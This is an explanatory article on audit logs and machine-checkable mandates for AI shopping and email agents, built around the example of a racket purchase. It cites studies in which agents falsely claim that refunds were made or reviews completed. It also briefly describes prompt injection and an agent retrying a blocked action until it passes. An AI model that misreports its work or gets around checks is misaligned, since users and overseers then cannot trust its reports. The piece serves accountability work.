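# Audit Logs for Automated Agents: How Users and Regulators Can Check That Instructions Were Followed

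## What does it mean to check that an agent followed your instructions?

An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions, kept so that others can check them later. Accountants and computer administrators have long relied on such records. They now matter to many more people, because people let software handle their purchases, emails, bookings and account settings and decide for itself how to do it. Suppose that on Monday a shopper types this to a shopping assistant: "Buy a beginner's racket and balls from this shop, under $300 in total, delivered by Friday, nothing flimsy." She does not watch it work, and a few minutes later it replies that it has placed the order.

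To check the assistant's work, she has to find out what it did, whether that matched what she asked for, and whether she can believe the evidence for both.

When a user asks software to order something for her, the parcel that arrives is partial evidence of what the software did. It does not show whether the software also opened a store account in her name, agreed to marketing emails, or placed the order twice and cancelled one copy. Her bank statement adds an amount and a date. She needs a record of the software's steps to check the rest.

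Matching compares the record with the instruction, so it requires both. Her instruction contains several stated preferences, or limits and choices that the user has expressed, and some are easier to check than others. If the goods cost $289 and tax and delivery bring the bill to $312, the software fairly plainly exceeded her limit of "under $300 in total." A program could check this once someone had put the limit into a fixed form. "Nothing flimsy" is harder to check because two reasonable people could hold the same racket and disagree, and a longer log would probably not settle the disagreement.

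If the company behind an assistant sends a user a list of the assistant's actions, she needs to know who wrote the list, who could have edited it since, and whether it leaves anything out before she can believe it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that auditors of company accounts already distinguish occurrence (the recorded events really happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Integrity is a separate property, which means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, so a log can have integrity and still omit events.

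Whether the software followed its instructions, whether its log can be trusted, and whether the log contains enough detail to check are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. An honest and complete log may show that the software overspent, while an order that followed the instructions may come with a log that outsiders have no reason to trust. A trustworthy log may also lack the one detail that matters. Suppose the user asked for a parcel to be "delivered by Friday" and it arrives the following Monday. Either the software picked a slow delivery option or the carrier lost a van, and telling which requires the delivery date that the shop displayed at checkout. If nobody recorded that date, the claim that the software followed the instruction is undecidable, meaning that the available records can neither support nor contradict it.

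### The parties and the log

An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, today usually with a language model at its core. The model only produces text. A program called a harness runs the model, picks out requests such as "put item 5512 in the basket", carries them out with tools (a browser, a payment service, a mail account) and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. This repeats until the model's output contains no more requests. According to *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the harness also records what happened during the run.

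The user is the person who gives the instruction. The operator is the company that runs the agent and usually holds its records. Someone who runs an open-source harness on her own laptop is both, and can open the log whenever she likes. The buyer of the racket, in the ordinary case, has a chat window. Somewhere on the operator's servers there may be a few dozen lines of this sort:

`2026-11-30 10:02:14  place_order  racket-5512, balls-3  total=259.00  confirmed`

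The message in the chat window is no substitute for those lines, because a language model writes it and nothing ensures that it matches the log. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. When airline and retail agents failed at their task, they claimed in nearly half of their closing messages that a refund, a return or some other change had been made when it had not. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve newer models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a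 false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. None of these studies concerns shopping for rackets, so the exact rates may not carry over. But all three studies found the errors by comparing the summary with other evidence, and in a dispute the summary is what the two sides disagree about.

Many errands don't need a formal record. In a short opinion piece, *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the business adviser Neely (2026) calls formal records for an agent that books a meeting "governance theatre". Neely thinks they are needed when an agent spends money, commits a business to something or advises a customer. The racket errand only just meets that test.

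### Hashes and digital signatures

Most proposals for making a log believable use two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if the data changes. SHA-256, one of the hash functions in *Secure Hash Standard* (2015) from the US standards agency NIST, turns a text of practically any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and there is no publicly known way to construct two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the user had stored the hash of the log line above on Monday, and the operator later produced a line with a total of 295.00, her laptop would show the mismatch. In Zhao's worked example of an agent that emails documents, the mail gateway computes the hash of every attachment so that an auditor can tell whether the file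 that left the firm is the one a person approved. But if the old hash is stored beside the log on the operator's server, whoever edits the log can also replace the hash.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign an order confirmation, the shop's computer hashes the text and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The user's computer then hashes the text it received and uses the shop's public key to test whether the signature fits. If someone changes the price of the racket from $229 to $129 after the shop signs, the test fails. Anyone can compute a hash, but only the holder of the private key should be able to make a signature that passes, so a signed confirmation is evidence that the shop approved those words. It isn't evidence that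 the words are true, because a shop can sign a wrong delivery date and an operator can sign a false log. Dai and colleagues make the same point about hashes and signatures that a harness computes over its own record, which show that the record hasn't changed since the harness wrote it but not that it was accurate then.

Signatures can also become less secure over time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out which signature methods in current use are vulnerable to quantum computers and which ones should replace them. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, and said that the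 newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. These risks hardly matter for a $259 order, but they are a good reason to use the newer methods to sign a log that a regulator may open years from now.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, three terms that are often used interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with a policy and can assign responsibility for a violation. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and make available enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of using that evidence to reconstruct and judge what happened. An agent can therefore be auditable even if nobody ever audits it. An auditor can also examine an agent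 that left too little evidence, in which case the result is "undecidable".

Their framework gives the auditor five questions. Three are the same ones the buyer of the racket faces, and the other two are in what context an action took place and who was responsible for it. Context is part of what was done, because an order that went through after the shop had rejected two earlier attempts is a different event from one that went through straight away. Working out responsibility is a further step. If the racket cost too much, the fault might lie with the model, the harness, a wrong price on the shop's page, or a user who forgot about tax. An auditor can use a log to narrow this down, but the log doesn't settle who should pay.

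Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This follows almost directly from their definition of accountability. The claim fails under a looser definition, because an operator that refunds every disputed order compensates the user without anyone finding out what happened. Such a policy may well be sensible for small purchases, but it does little for a person whose agent emailed the wrong client, and it gives a regulator no way to tell how often an agent breaks its instructions.

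### Where the idea comes from

In accounting, an audit trail is the set of detailed documents behind the summary entries in a ledger. It lets a reader trace an entry such as "sports equipment, $259" back to the receipt. Under an international standard for assurance work, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao borrows the vocabulary of this tradition and also applies these two tests to claims about agents, but leaves aside other parts of professional practice, such as sampling and auditor independence.

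Computer security adopted the term "audit trail" for a chronological record of activity on a system, and added a rule about who controls it. The process that writes the trail typically runs with privileges that ordinary users lack, so the people being monitored cannot turn it off or edit the record. A harness that records its own actions does not fit this rule well. Some voting machines are closer to the racket case. They print each vote on paper, partly so that the voter, who gave the instruction, can check that the machine recorded her choice correctly.

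The literature on algorithmic accountability grew out of a different concern, that computers had begun to make decisions about people under rules those people could not see. Legal scholars had been calling for transparency for about twenty years when Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing a system's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that it treated people properly.

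Publishing a program's code is insufficient for several reasons. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from it. In machine learning, the code contains only the learning method, while the rule that decides cases is learned from data. Systems also change, so the published version may be out of date by the time anyone has studied it. Most important for agents, a person who has read the rule may still not know whether anyone applied it in her case. Kroll and colleagues use the example of a lottery that gives each participant a random number. Someone could inspect every line of the program and still be unable to tell whether the published result came from an honest run or whether the operator reran the lottery until it produced the result they wanted.

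The article also argues that disclosure is unnecessary, because a system's designers can build in evidence from the start. Cryptographic techniques let an agency commit to a rule before it knows whom the rule will affect and later prove, without revealing the rule, that it used it. Such a proof establishes procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules governed every case. It does not make the rules good, as the article concedes. In reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) goes further, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes.

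The argument about source code applies to the shopping agent with little change. Even if the operator published the whole harness and the model, the user would still not know what the agent bought at 10:02 on Monday. Kim's objection applies less well because of who makes the rule.

Nearly all of this literature is about people who are subject to a system's decisions. Kroll and colleagues write about loan applicants, visa applicants and taxpayers. *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), from Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, lists uses such as sorting résumés, allocating benefits and estimating someone's risk of committing a crime. In such cases an institution writes the rule, and the person it is applied to may object to the rule itself. She may also need other people's results to make her case, since discrimination seldom shows in a single decision.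 The institution can have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a tax office that published the warning signs it looks for would help tax cheats avoid them.

The user of an agent is in a different position from someone about whom a system makes a decision. She wrote the rule, so nobody needs to hide it from her, and her complaint is that the software didn't follow it. She could test that complaint on a single purchase, without comparing thousands of customers, but she lacks the record. The same person can be in both positions within a minute. If the shop's fraud filter declines her card, her agent's log can record the refusal, but the reason is in the system that was making a decision about her.

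## What must a record contain to settle whether an instruction was followed?

The buyer of the racket needs different records from her agent's log depending on which statement she wants to check. Zhao therefore starts with the kind of statement that companies publish about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email", and works back to the records needed to check it.

### Auditable claims

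In Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which links what an auditor might find in those records to a verdict

All four have to be specified before anyone reads a record. Otherwise, an operator that finds eleven unapproved emails in its March log could decide afterwards that the claim covered only emails with attachments. "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition because it refers to no policy, period or record.

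The racket buyer could make her complaint auditable in a few lines. The policy is the $300 limit as she typed it on Monday, and the actions are all the purchases the agent made for her that day. The records are the shop's order confirmation and her bank's card statement. Under the decision rule, an auditor adds up every charge, including tax and delivery, and compares the total with the limit. If she raises the limit to $350 on Tuesday, that is a new version of the policy and doesn't apply to Monday's order.

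An auditor who applies the rule can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported when every recorded action in scope conformed and there is evidence that the records captured all such actions. In all other cases it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Some violations consist of a missing step, such as sending an email without approval. To establish such a violation, the auditor also needs to know that the approval log is complete for the relevant period, because the approval may have been given but not logged.

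One exception contradicts a claim about "every" email, however many other emails were approved. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to check all the emails and also rule out any that no record mentions. Zhao proves that the agent's own log alone cannot rule those out. This asymmetry favours the person with a complaint. The racket buyer has to establish one overcharge, while an operator that advertises "our agent never exceeds your limit" needs evidence about every purchase its agent has made for anyone.

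### The external-email case

Zhao follows one claim through five states of the evidence, A to E. Zhao invented the records as a teaching example and ran no agent, so the case explains the method but does not show how often agents misbehave.

A firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Three systems keep records. The agent writes its own log. An authorization server logs each permission, or grant, that it issues. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

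Zhao rewrites the firm's sentence as a claim about version 3 of a policy, P-7, for 1 to 31 March 2026. Under P-7, each email sent outside the firm with an attachment must be covered by a grant that contains the recipient's address and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email leaves, and grants that the agent obtains for itself do not count. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The rewritten claim leaves out emails without attachments, a limit that customers could not learn from the firm's original sentence.

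In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though the task involves just one outside lawyer. The auditor can determine from the configuration what the agent was able to do, but not whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no record of any email.

State B adds the three logs for one email, tx-19. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the server logged that a user, Alvarez, had approved grant g-5531 for a particular recipient and file. The agent logged the email three seconds later under the same grant number, and a second after that the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient with a matching hash. This email complied with P-7. Three separately written records agreeing is strong evidence of that, but it covers only one of the month's emails.

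State C concerns an email, tx-23, which the gateway logged as delivered to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez in the chat interface but no grant number. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant for this email, and it contains no matching grant. This email therefore contradicts the March claim, however the firm handled the rest of that month's emails.

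In State D, the agent's entry for an email, tx-31, has no grant number and no correlation identifier, a shared code that lets an auditor match entries in different logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. The auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the email or the approval disappeared with the log, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

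That lost hour could affect the press email too. If grants stay valid for a week, an hour missing from the server's log anywhere in the week before 6 March might have contained a grant for the email, and the result would change from a contradiction to undecidable. A firm that wants definite verdicts therefore has a reason to make its grants expire sooner.

In State E, the agent's log carries valid signatures and each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so it passes every integrity test. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. If the agent sent the fourth email, it broke P-7, because the server has no grant for that email. The verdict on this email is undecidable until another record,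 such as a gateway identifier for the program that connected, shows who sent it.

The press email alone contradicts the March claim. Even if that email had a proper grant, the claim would lack support until the auditor had matched every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant. The undecidable emails still show that next month the firm should log a correlation identifier on every email and the identity of the sending program at the gateway. Zhao has not tried the method on real records, but suggests testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of logs, deleting some fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reach the correct verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct.

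### Why a confirmation click is not enough

The press email counts as a violation even though Alvarez apparently clicked "confirm", because the agent's own interface recorded that click and only the agent's log connects it with the press address and the file. The interface could have displayed "Send the summary to our outside lawyer?", and a fault in the agent could have put a different address into the send command after Alvarez clicked "confirm". The agent's log could then look exactly as it does in State C.

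A grant under P-7 ties the approval to the action's arguments, the values that determine what the action does. For an email, these are the recipient and the attachment. The agent passes both to the authorization server, which prompts the person for approval and logs the answer, the address and the file's hash. After the email is sent, the auditor compares the logged address and hash with the gateway's entry. If the agent switched the recipient or changed one character of the document, the two records will not match.

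Zhao argues that a record outside the agent's control must contain the approved arguments. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action with its arguments, but no independent record shows that anyone approved a particular email this way. The surviving records could then be identical whether a person approved that exact email or nobody did. A rule that returned "supported" would be wrong if nobody had approved it, so a sound rule cannot return "supported" in this case.

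*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since adopted, takes a similar position. It says that a user's confirmation in the agent's own interface does not amount to authorization. The agent must turn that confirmation into a grant from the authorization server, which can ask the user through a separate channel such as an app on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues concede that part of this still needs design work, because the existing protocol for such requests fits poorly when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

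A software company's proposal goes further and binds the authorization to the exact request. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes a signed record, the Permit, that contains a hash of the request body when the system authorized it. A second record contains a hash of the body actually sent, and an auditor checks that the two hashes match. The hashes do not cover the request's destination, so the same body sent elsewhere would still match unless a further signature covered the whole request. A Permit also records an authorization decision that software may make without asking anyone, so P-7 would still require evidence that a person approved it.

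A grant does not show what Alvarez understood when approving it. Requiring a separate approval for every action may make this worse, because people who face many prompts tend to accept whatever the machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias. Zhao proposes letting people approve a defined batch, which an auditor can still check against the log. That reduces the number of prompts, but each approval covers more documents, and the logs do not show whether anyone opened them.

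### Five dimensions of auditability

Zhao's definition extends the framework of Nian and colleagues, which applies to a single run of an agent. Their five questions for an auditor correspond to five "dimensions," or properties of the run and its record. Each dimension has two main measures.

| Dimension | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
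| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage: share of phases, such as an approval or a retry, that the record shows. Gap burden: number of steps, or amount of time, in the phases it lacks |
| Policy checkability | Decidability rate: share of rules that the record can decide. Detection latency: delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them. Chain depth: average length of the chain recovered |
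| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to signed entries. Verification cost: time needed to check the record |

Suppose the racket errand involved ten relevant actions, and reconstructing each one requires four fields: the tool, its arguments, the result and the time. A log that records only the tool and the time for all ten actions has an action coverage rate of 10/10 = 1 and a record fidelity of 2/4 = 0.5. Another log that records all four fields for eight of the actions has a coverage rate of 0.8 and a fidelity of 1. Nobody can work out the price of the order from the first log. The second may well show it, but one of the two missing actions could be a second order. Calculating the coverage rate also requires knowing that there were ten actions, which the second log doesn't show. A tester who set up the errand knows the total, but in a real dispute someone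 needs an outside record to establish it.

Lifecycle coverage matters most when something went wrong during the run. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and sends an email, and the log contains both actions. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved only the reworded second attempt. An auditor with this log cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the rule. A log that lacks one phase out of ten has a phase coverage of 0.9 whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden shows the difference. If a log contains no approval phase, an auditor cannot tell whether nobody asked for approval or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

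Nian and colleagues' main formal result, on policy checkability, is that an auditor cannot decide whether a rule was followed if a necessary field is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule. Recording more events of the same kind does not help. If a shopping log never includes delivery charges, an auditor cannot use it to check "under $300 in total" or any other rule that depends on the full cost, however many orders it covers. They call this "not a deep result", since it follows almost at once from their definition of a decidable rule. That definition is also stricter than it needs to be, because an incomplete log can still show a violation. If the log shows $320 for the racket alone, the order broke the limit whatever delivery cost. But an auditor can never confirm that an order complied when the log lacks a field on which the outcome depends.

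The result applies only to structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields, so it does not cover an instruction like "nothing flimsy". Whoever deploys the agent chooses the minimum scores a run must reach to count as auditable. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing these scores, and they have not measured all five dimensions on one deployed system.

Nobody can add a missing field afterwards. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. This helps identify which agent was responsible when logs have disappeared, but it cannot recover a price or an approval that nobody wrote down, or check whether an agent followed a rule.

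### The fields of a usable entry

The log line in the racket example had a time, an action, a total and a status. A version that could settle most disputes about the order might look like this:

```
time          2026-11-30 10:02:14
instruction   version 1: total under 300.00, arrives by 2026-12-04
action        place_order  racket-5512, balls-3  delivery=standard
returned      confirmed  goods=244.00 delivery=15.00 total=259.00 arrives=2026-12-04
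approval      not requested (within instruction)
earlier tries 10:01:37 delivery=express total=304.00 blocked: over limit
delegation    user > shopping agent > checkout tool
versions      model 4.1, harness 7.0, checkout tool 2.3
```

The record must identify the version of the instruction, because users change their minds and the order has to match the limit that applied at 10:02. It must include the action's full arguments, because "placed an order" could describe any basket and any address. It must also include what the tool returned, such as the promised delivery date, because this often shows whether the agent or someone else made a mistake.

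The entry records that the agent did not request approval. If the field were empty, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had made no request or somebody had forgotten to log one. The blocked attempt to exceed the limit matters less, since the agent then found a cheaper delivery option, but an auditor should know if there were a hundred such attempts. Times let an auditor put the instruction, the approval and the action in order, which P-7 requires because an approval counts only if it came before the email.

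When one agent delegates to another, the record must show what each agent asked of the next. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she cannot cancel. To ask for a refund, she has to know which of the three agents went wrong, but her own agent's log might show only that it passed on the request for a cheap fare.

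A record needs version numbers because the same figure can mean different things under different versions. If one version of the checkout tool returns the total before tax and the next returns it after tax, an auditor who does not know which one ran cannot tell whether the 259.00 includes tax. Operators also often claim that the agent in use is the one they documented, and Zhao lists the versions of the model, the tools and controls such as approval steps as the minimum evidence for that claim.

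Recording this much need not slow an agent down noticeably. Nian and colleagues built a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a policy, and logs the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. They report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the language model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The program wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and it records the immediate caller more reliably than the whole chain of delegation. Privacy is a harder problem, since an entry like the one above would often contain a home address or the text of an email.

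### What current proposals require

Several proposals for a common log format are circulating as Internet-Drafts, which are IETF working documents that expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) has the most detailed list of fields. Both it and the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual submissions. A working group supports the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, but that draft is mainly about identity and permission and lists only seven items as a minimum for audit logs.

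| Field | Sharif | Kasselman and colleagues, minimum list | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Optional hash of the input, optional policy reference | Not listed | Separate record of prompts and instructions |
| Action and arguments | Tool name, with arguments only as a hash | Action and resource, arguments not listed | Target and operation in the sample record, no arguments |
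| What the tool returned | Hash only | Not listed | Preferably a hash |
| Approval | Optional field for human intervention, separate entry for referral to a person | Authorization decision | Separate record of each change in permissions |
| Blocked attempts and retries | Blocked actions with optional reasons, no marker for retries | Refusals, as authorization decisions | User refusals, no marker for retries in the samples |
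| Delegation | Identity of the delegate, constraints optional | User or system on whose behalf the agent acts | Separate record with scope and constraints |
| Time | Required | Required | In every sample record |
| Versions | Agent version required, model and tool versions optional | Not listed | Optional evidence of what software was running |

The most serious gap in the minimum list of Kasselman and colleagues is that it does not require a log to record an action's arguments. A log can therefore show that an agent asked to send an email and received permission, without showing the recipient. Zhao finds the same omission in the version the working group adopted. The reference software for Munoz's Permit, which is meant to satisfy the minimum list, also leaves the field for the delegated user empty, so its records may not identify the person the agent was acting for.

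Sharif's draft covers the arguments but forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, to protect personal data. A hash is enough to check whether the agent sent the approved document, but it is much less useful for checking "under $300 in total", because nobody can recover a price just by reading a hash. The draft allows operators to keep the original data in a separate system linked to the log entry, but the audit then also depends on that system surviving. Hashing also protects privacy less when only a few values are possible. Someone who knew everything in the shop's response except the total could find it by hashing the response with each of the 30,000 prices from $0.01 to $300.00 and seeing which hash matched.

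The same draft is stricter than the other two about blocked attempts. Each entry must state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, and a decision to block an action must be logged before the action would have run. An entry written afterwards is poor evidence that any check took place. The first version of Sharif's draft, from March 2026, lacked this requirement, and the August revision added it after comments from people who had implemented the format. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the revision calls for two entries for any action that changes something outside the agent, one for the decision to allow it and one for the result.

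Kühlewind and Birkholz come closest to what the racket buyer needs, because their trail begins with her instruction. A shared identifier links the record of what she typed to the records of what the agent did, and an auditor could use the times on those records to work out which version of the instruction applied. The sample records are less complete than the plan. One shows that an agent with permission to write to a calendar created an event, but leaves out the event's date and guests. The field names are placeholders, and Kühlewind and Birkholz don't claim that their draft handles a shop that refuses to record what happened at its end.

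Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting them to data and services, so a common log format would be easy to spread through it. But Duraphe reports in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. MCP's July 2026 release gave companies a central way to decide which agents may connect to which systems. A firm can use this to keep an agent out of the mail system, but once it lets the agent in, finding out which file went to which address still depends on what the harness and the mail system record.

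## How can instructions be written so that a machine can check them?

The racket buyer typed "under $300 in total" in an English sentence, but a program can use that limit only if it is written in a fixed format. Payment companies have therefore begun to define mandates, signed and machine-readable statements of what a user has authorized an agent to do. A computer can check an order against a mandate before any payment is made, and an auditor can repeat the check months later.

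Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* contains the core rules of AP2's current version. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes a similar format, developed with Google and published in March 2026. Its sample instruction resembles the racket buyer's: "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse." But the sample has no deadline or quality preference, the parts of her instruction that cause the most trouble.

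### Who does what, and where the user signs

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the products, fills the basket and places the order.
- The merchant is the shop. It signs the basket and is responsible for stock and prices.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the payment details for the purchase.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the shop.
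- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what the agent wants permission to do and collects her approval.

The trusted surface must be ordinary code with no language model in it, because a model may follow instructions contained in text it reads, such as a product description. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent this attack, called prompt injection, and therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The checks on mandates must also run in ordinary code, even at a shop that uses its own agent to deal with customers.

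One company may fill several or all of these roles, which affects how much the user's approval proves. An outside issuer that shops and wallets trust can put a credential on her phone, which then signs the mandate. Alternatively, the agent's operator can show her the mandate in its own app and sign with its own key once she approves. The signature then shows only that the operator says she approved, which is weak evidence if the two later disagree about what she approved. The operator has to keep the key out of the agent's reach, but this protects only against a manipulated agent, not a dishonest operator.

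Even so, a mandate is better evidence than the confirmation click in Zhao's press-email case, because the screen displays the exact limits and the signature covers them.

### Open and closed mandates

A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and where, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. The credential provider, the payment processor and any card network involved check the payment mandate.

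Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, while a closed mandate authorizes a specific basket or payment. A user who is still at the screen when the basket is ready can approve the closed mandates herself. The racket buyer will have left by then, so she approves open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. Each open mandate contains the public half of the agent's key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without the private half.

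Hashes tie these documents together. At checkout, the shop signs a description of the basket, including the items and the total. Both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed description, so they would fail the test if anyone attached them to a different basket. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate behind it, and the open payment mandate can contain a hash of the open checkout mandate.

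AP2 also uses selective disclosure, which limits what each checker sees. If the user had approved three shops, the signed list would contain three hashes, and the agent would reveal to each shop only the name behind its own hash. The name behind a plain hash would be easy to guess, as a price would be, so AP2 requires each hash to include random data. Whoever tests a limit still has to see it, though zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden value meets a condition, might remove that need.

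VI arranges much the same material in three layers. In the top layer, which lasts about a year, the credential provider vouches for the user and for the key on her device. She uses that key to sign the middle layer, which contains her limits and the agent's public key and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the bottom layer when it buys something, and that signature is valid for about five minutes. The bottom layer has one half for the card network and another for the shop, and a shared hash shows that both concern the same basket.

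### Encoding the racket order

AP2 has ten ready-made constraints. Its *Checkout Mandate* defines two, which cover the permitted shops and products. Its *Payment Mandate* defines the other eight, which cover the amount, the payees, the cards or other means of payment, the companies that may initiate the payment, the payment date, repeat purchases, a budget across several purchases, and the link to a checkout mandate.

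| Words of the instruction | Constraint in AP2 | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| "from this shop" | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Merchant and credential provider |
| "racket and balls" | Line items, by product number and quantity | Merchant |
| "under $300 in total" | Amount range | Credential provider |
| "delivered by Friday" | None, needs an extension | Merchant, if it supports the extension |
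| "beginner's", "nothing flimsy" | None | Nobody |

On Monday at 10:00 the agent reads her message, looks through the shop's catalogue and drafts two open mandates. The trusted surface displays them and she approves with her fingerprint. In simplified form, she has approved this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
allowed merchants   this shop
line items          1 of: racket-5512, racket-5530, racket-5547
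                    1 of: balls-3
agent key           public key of the shopping agent
expires             2026-11-30 11:00

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
allowed payees      this shop
amount range        USD, max 29999
reference           hash of the open checkout mandate
agent key           public key of the shopping agent
expires             2026-11-30 11:00
```

She never mentioned an expiry time. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and its sample mandates last an hour.

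The maximum is 29999 because AP2 counts in cents and allows the maximum itself, so 30000 would let through an order for exactly $300. The unit is easy to get wrong because AP2's definition of the constraint calls for a whole number of cents, but the example below it has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If an agent wrote 300 and meant dollars, a credential provider that followed the definition would refuse anything over $3. The opposite mistake is worse, since a provider that read 29999 as dollars would allow almost $30,000.

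The line-item rule requires the basket to contain exactly one of the three rackets and exactly one pack of balls. An agent that added a $12 grip, or put in two rackets to be safe, would fail the test. The drawback of such a strict rule is that the agent has to find acceptable products before the user leaves.

AP2 has no constraint for "delivered by Friday". Its execution date constraint limits when the payment may take place. Anyone can define a new constraint by giving it a unique name, a list of fields (noting which ones the agent may hide) and a procedure for testing it. For the racket, the procedure could compare the delivery date in the signed basket with 4 December. The shop would first have to add a delivery date to the basket, because the one in AP2's own example describes delivery only as "Standard Shipping".

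The shop would also have to support the new constraint. AP2 requires a checker to treat any constraint it does not recognize as failed, which is safer than ignoring a limit the user set. As a result, a user who adds a delivery limit can have her agent buy unattended only from shops that have adopted the extension. Other shops can return an error that brings her back to approve the final basket herself.

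Outsiders have begun to propose extensions to VI. One individual draft submitted to the IETF defines a family of constraints on conditions in the surrounding environment and requires cryptographic evidence about those conditions before a purchase goes ahead. The draft sets the rules a constraint must meet to belong to the family but leaves the individual constraints to later work.

A delivery constraint would check the date the shop promises, not when the parcel arrives. It would still be useful, because the signed basket would then include the promised date, which an auditor needs if the parcel comes late.

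"Beginner's" and "nothing flimsy" are harder for a machine to check. VI has fields for descriptions such as brand, colour and size, but it treats them as background information and enforces only things like the amount and the payee by machine. The agent can turn the words into a list of product numbers, as it did with the three rackets above, and the shop can then test whether the order is on the list. But no constraint can establish whether the list was a fair reading of her words, because her preferences are not precise rules.

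AP2's design summary gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to encode, but "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of seats, and the ticket seller may not have published product numbers for those seats when the user signs.

### Two baskets, one within the limit

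Suppose the agent chooses racket-5512 at $229 and the balls at $15. Delivery adds $15 and tax $21, for a total of $280. The shop signs this basket, and the agent signs a closed payment mandate for 28000 cents and a closed checkout mandate for the basket.

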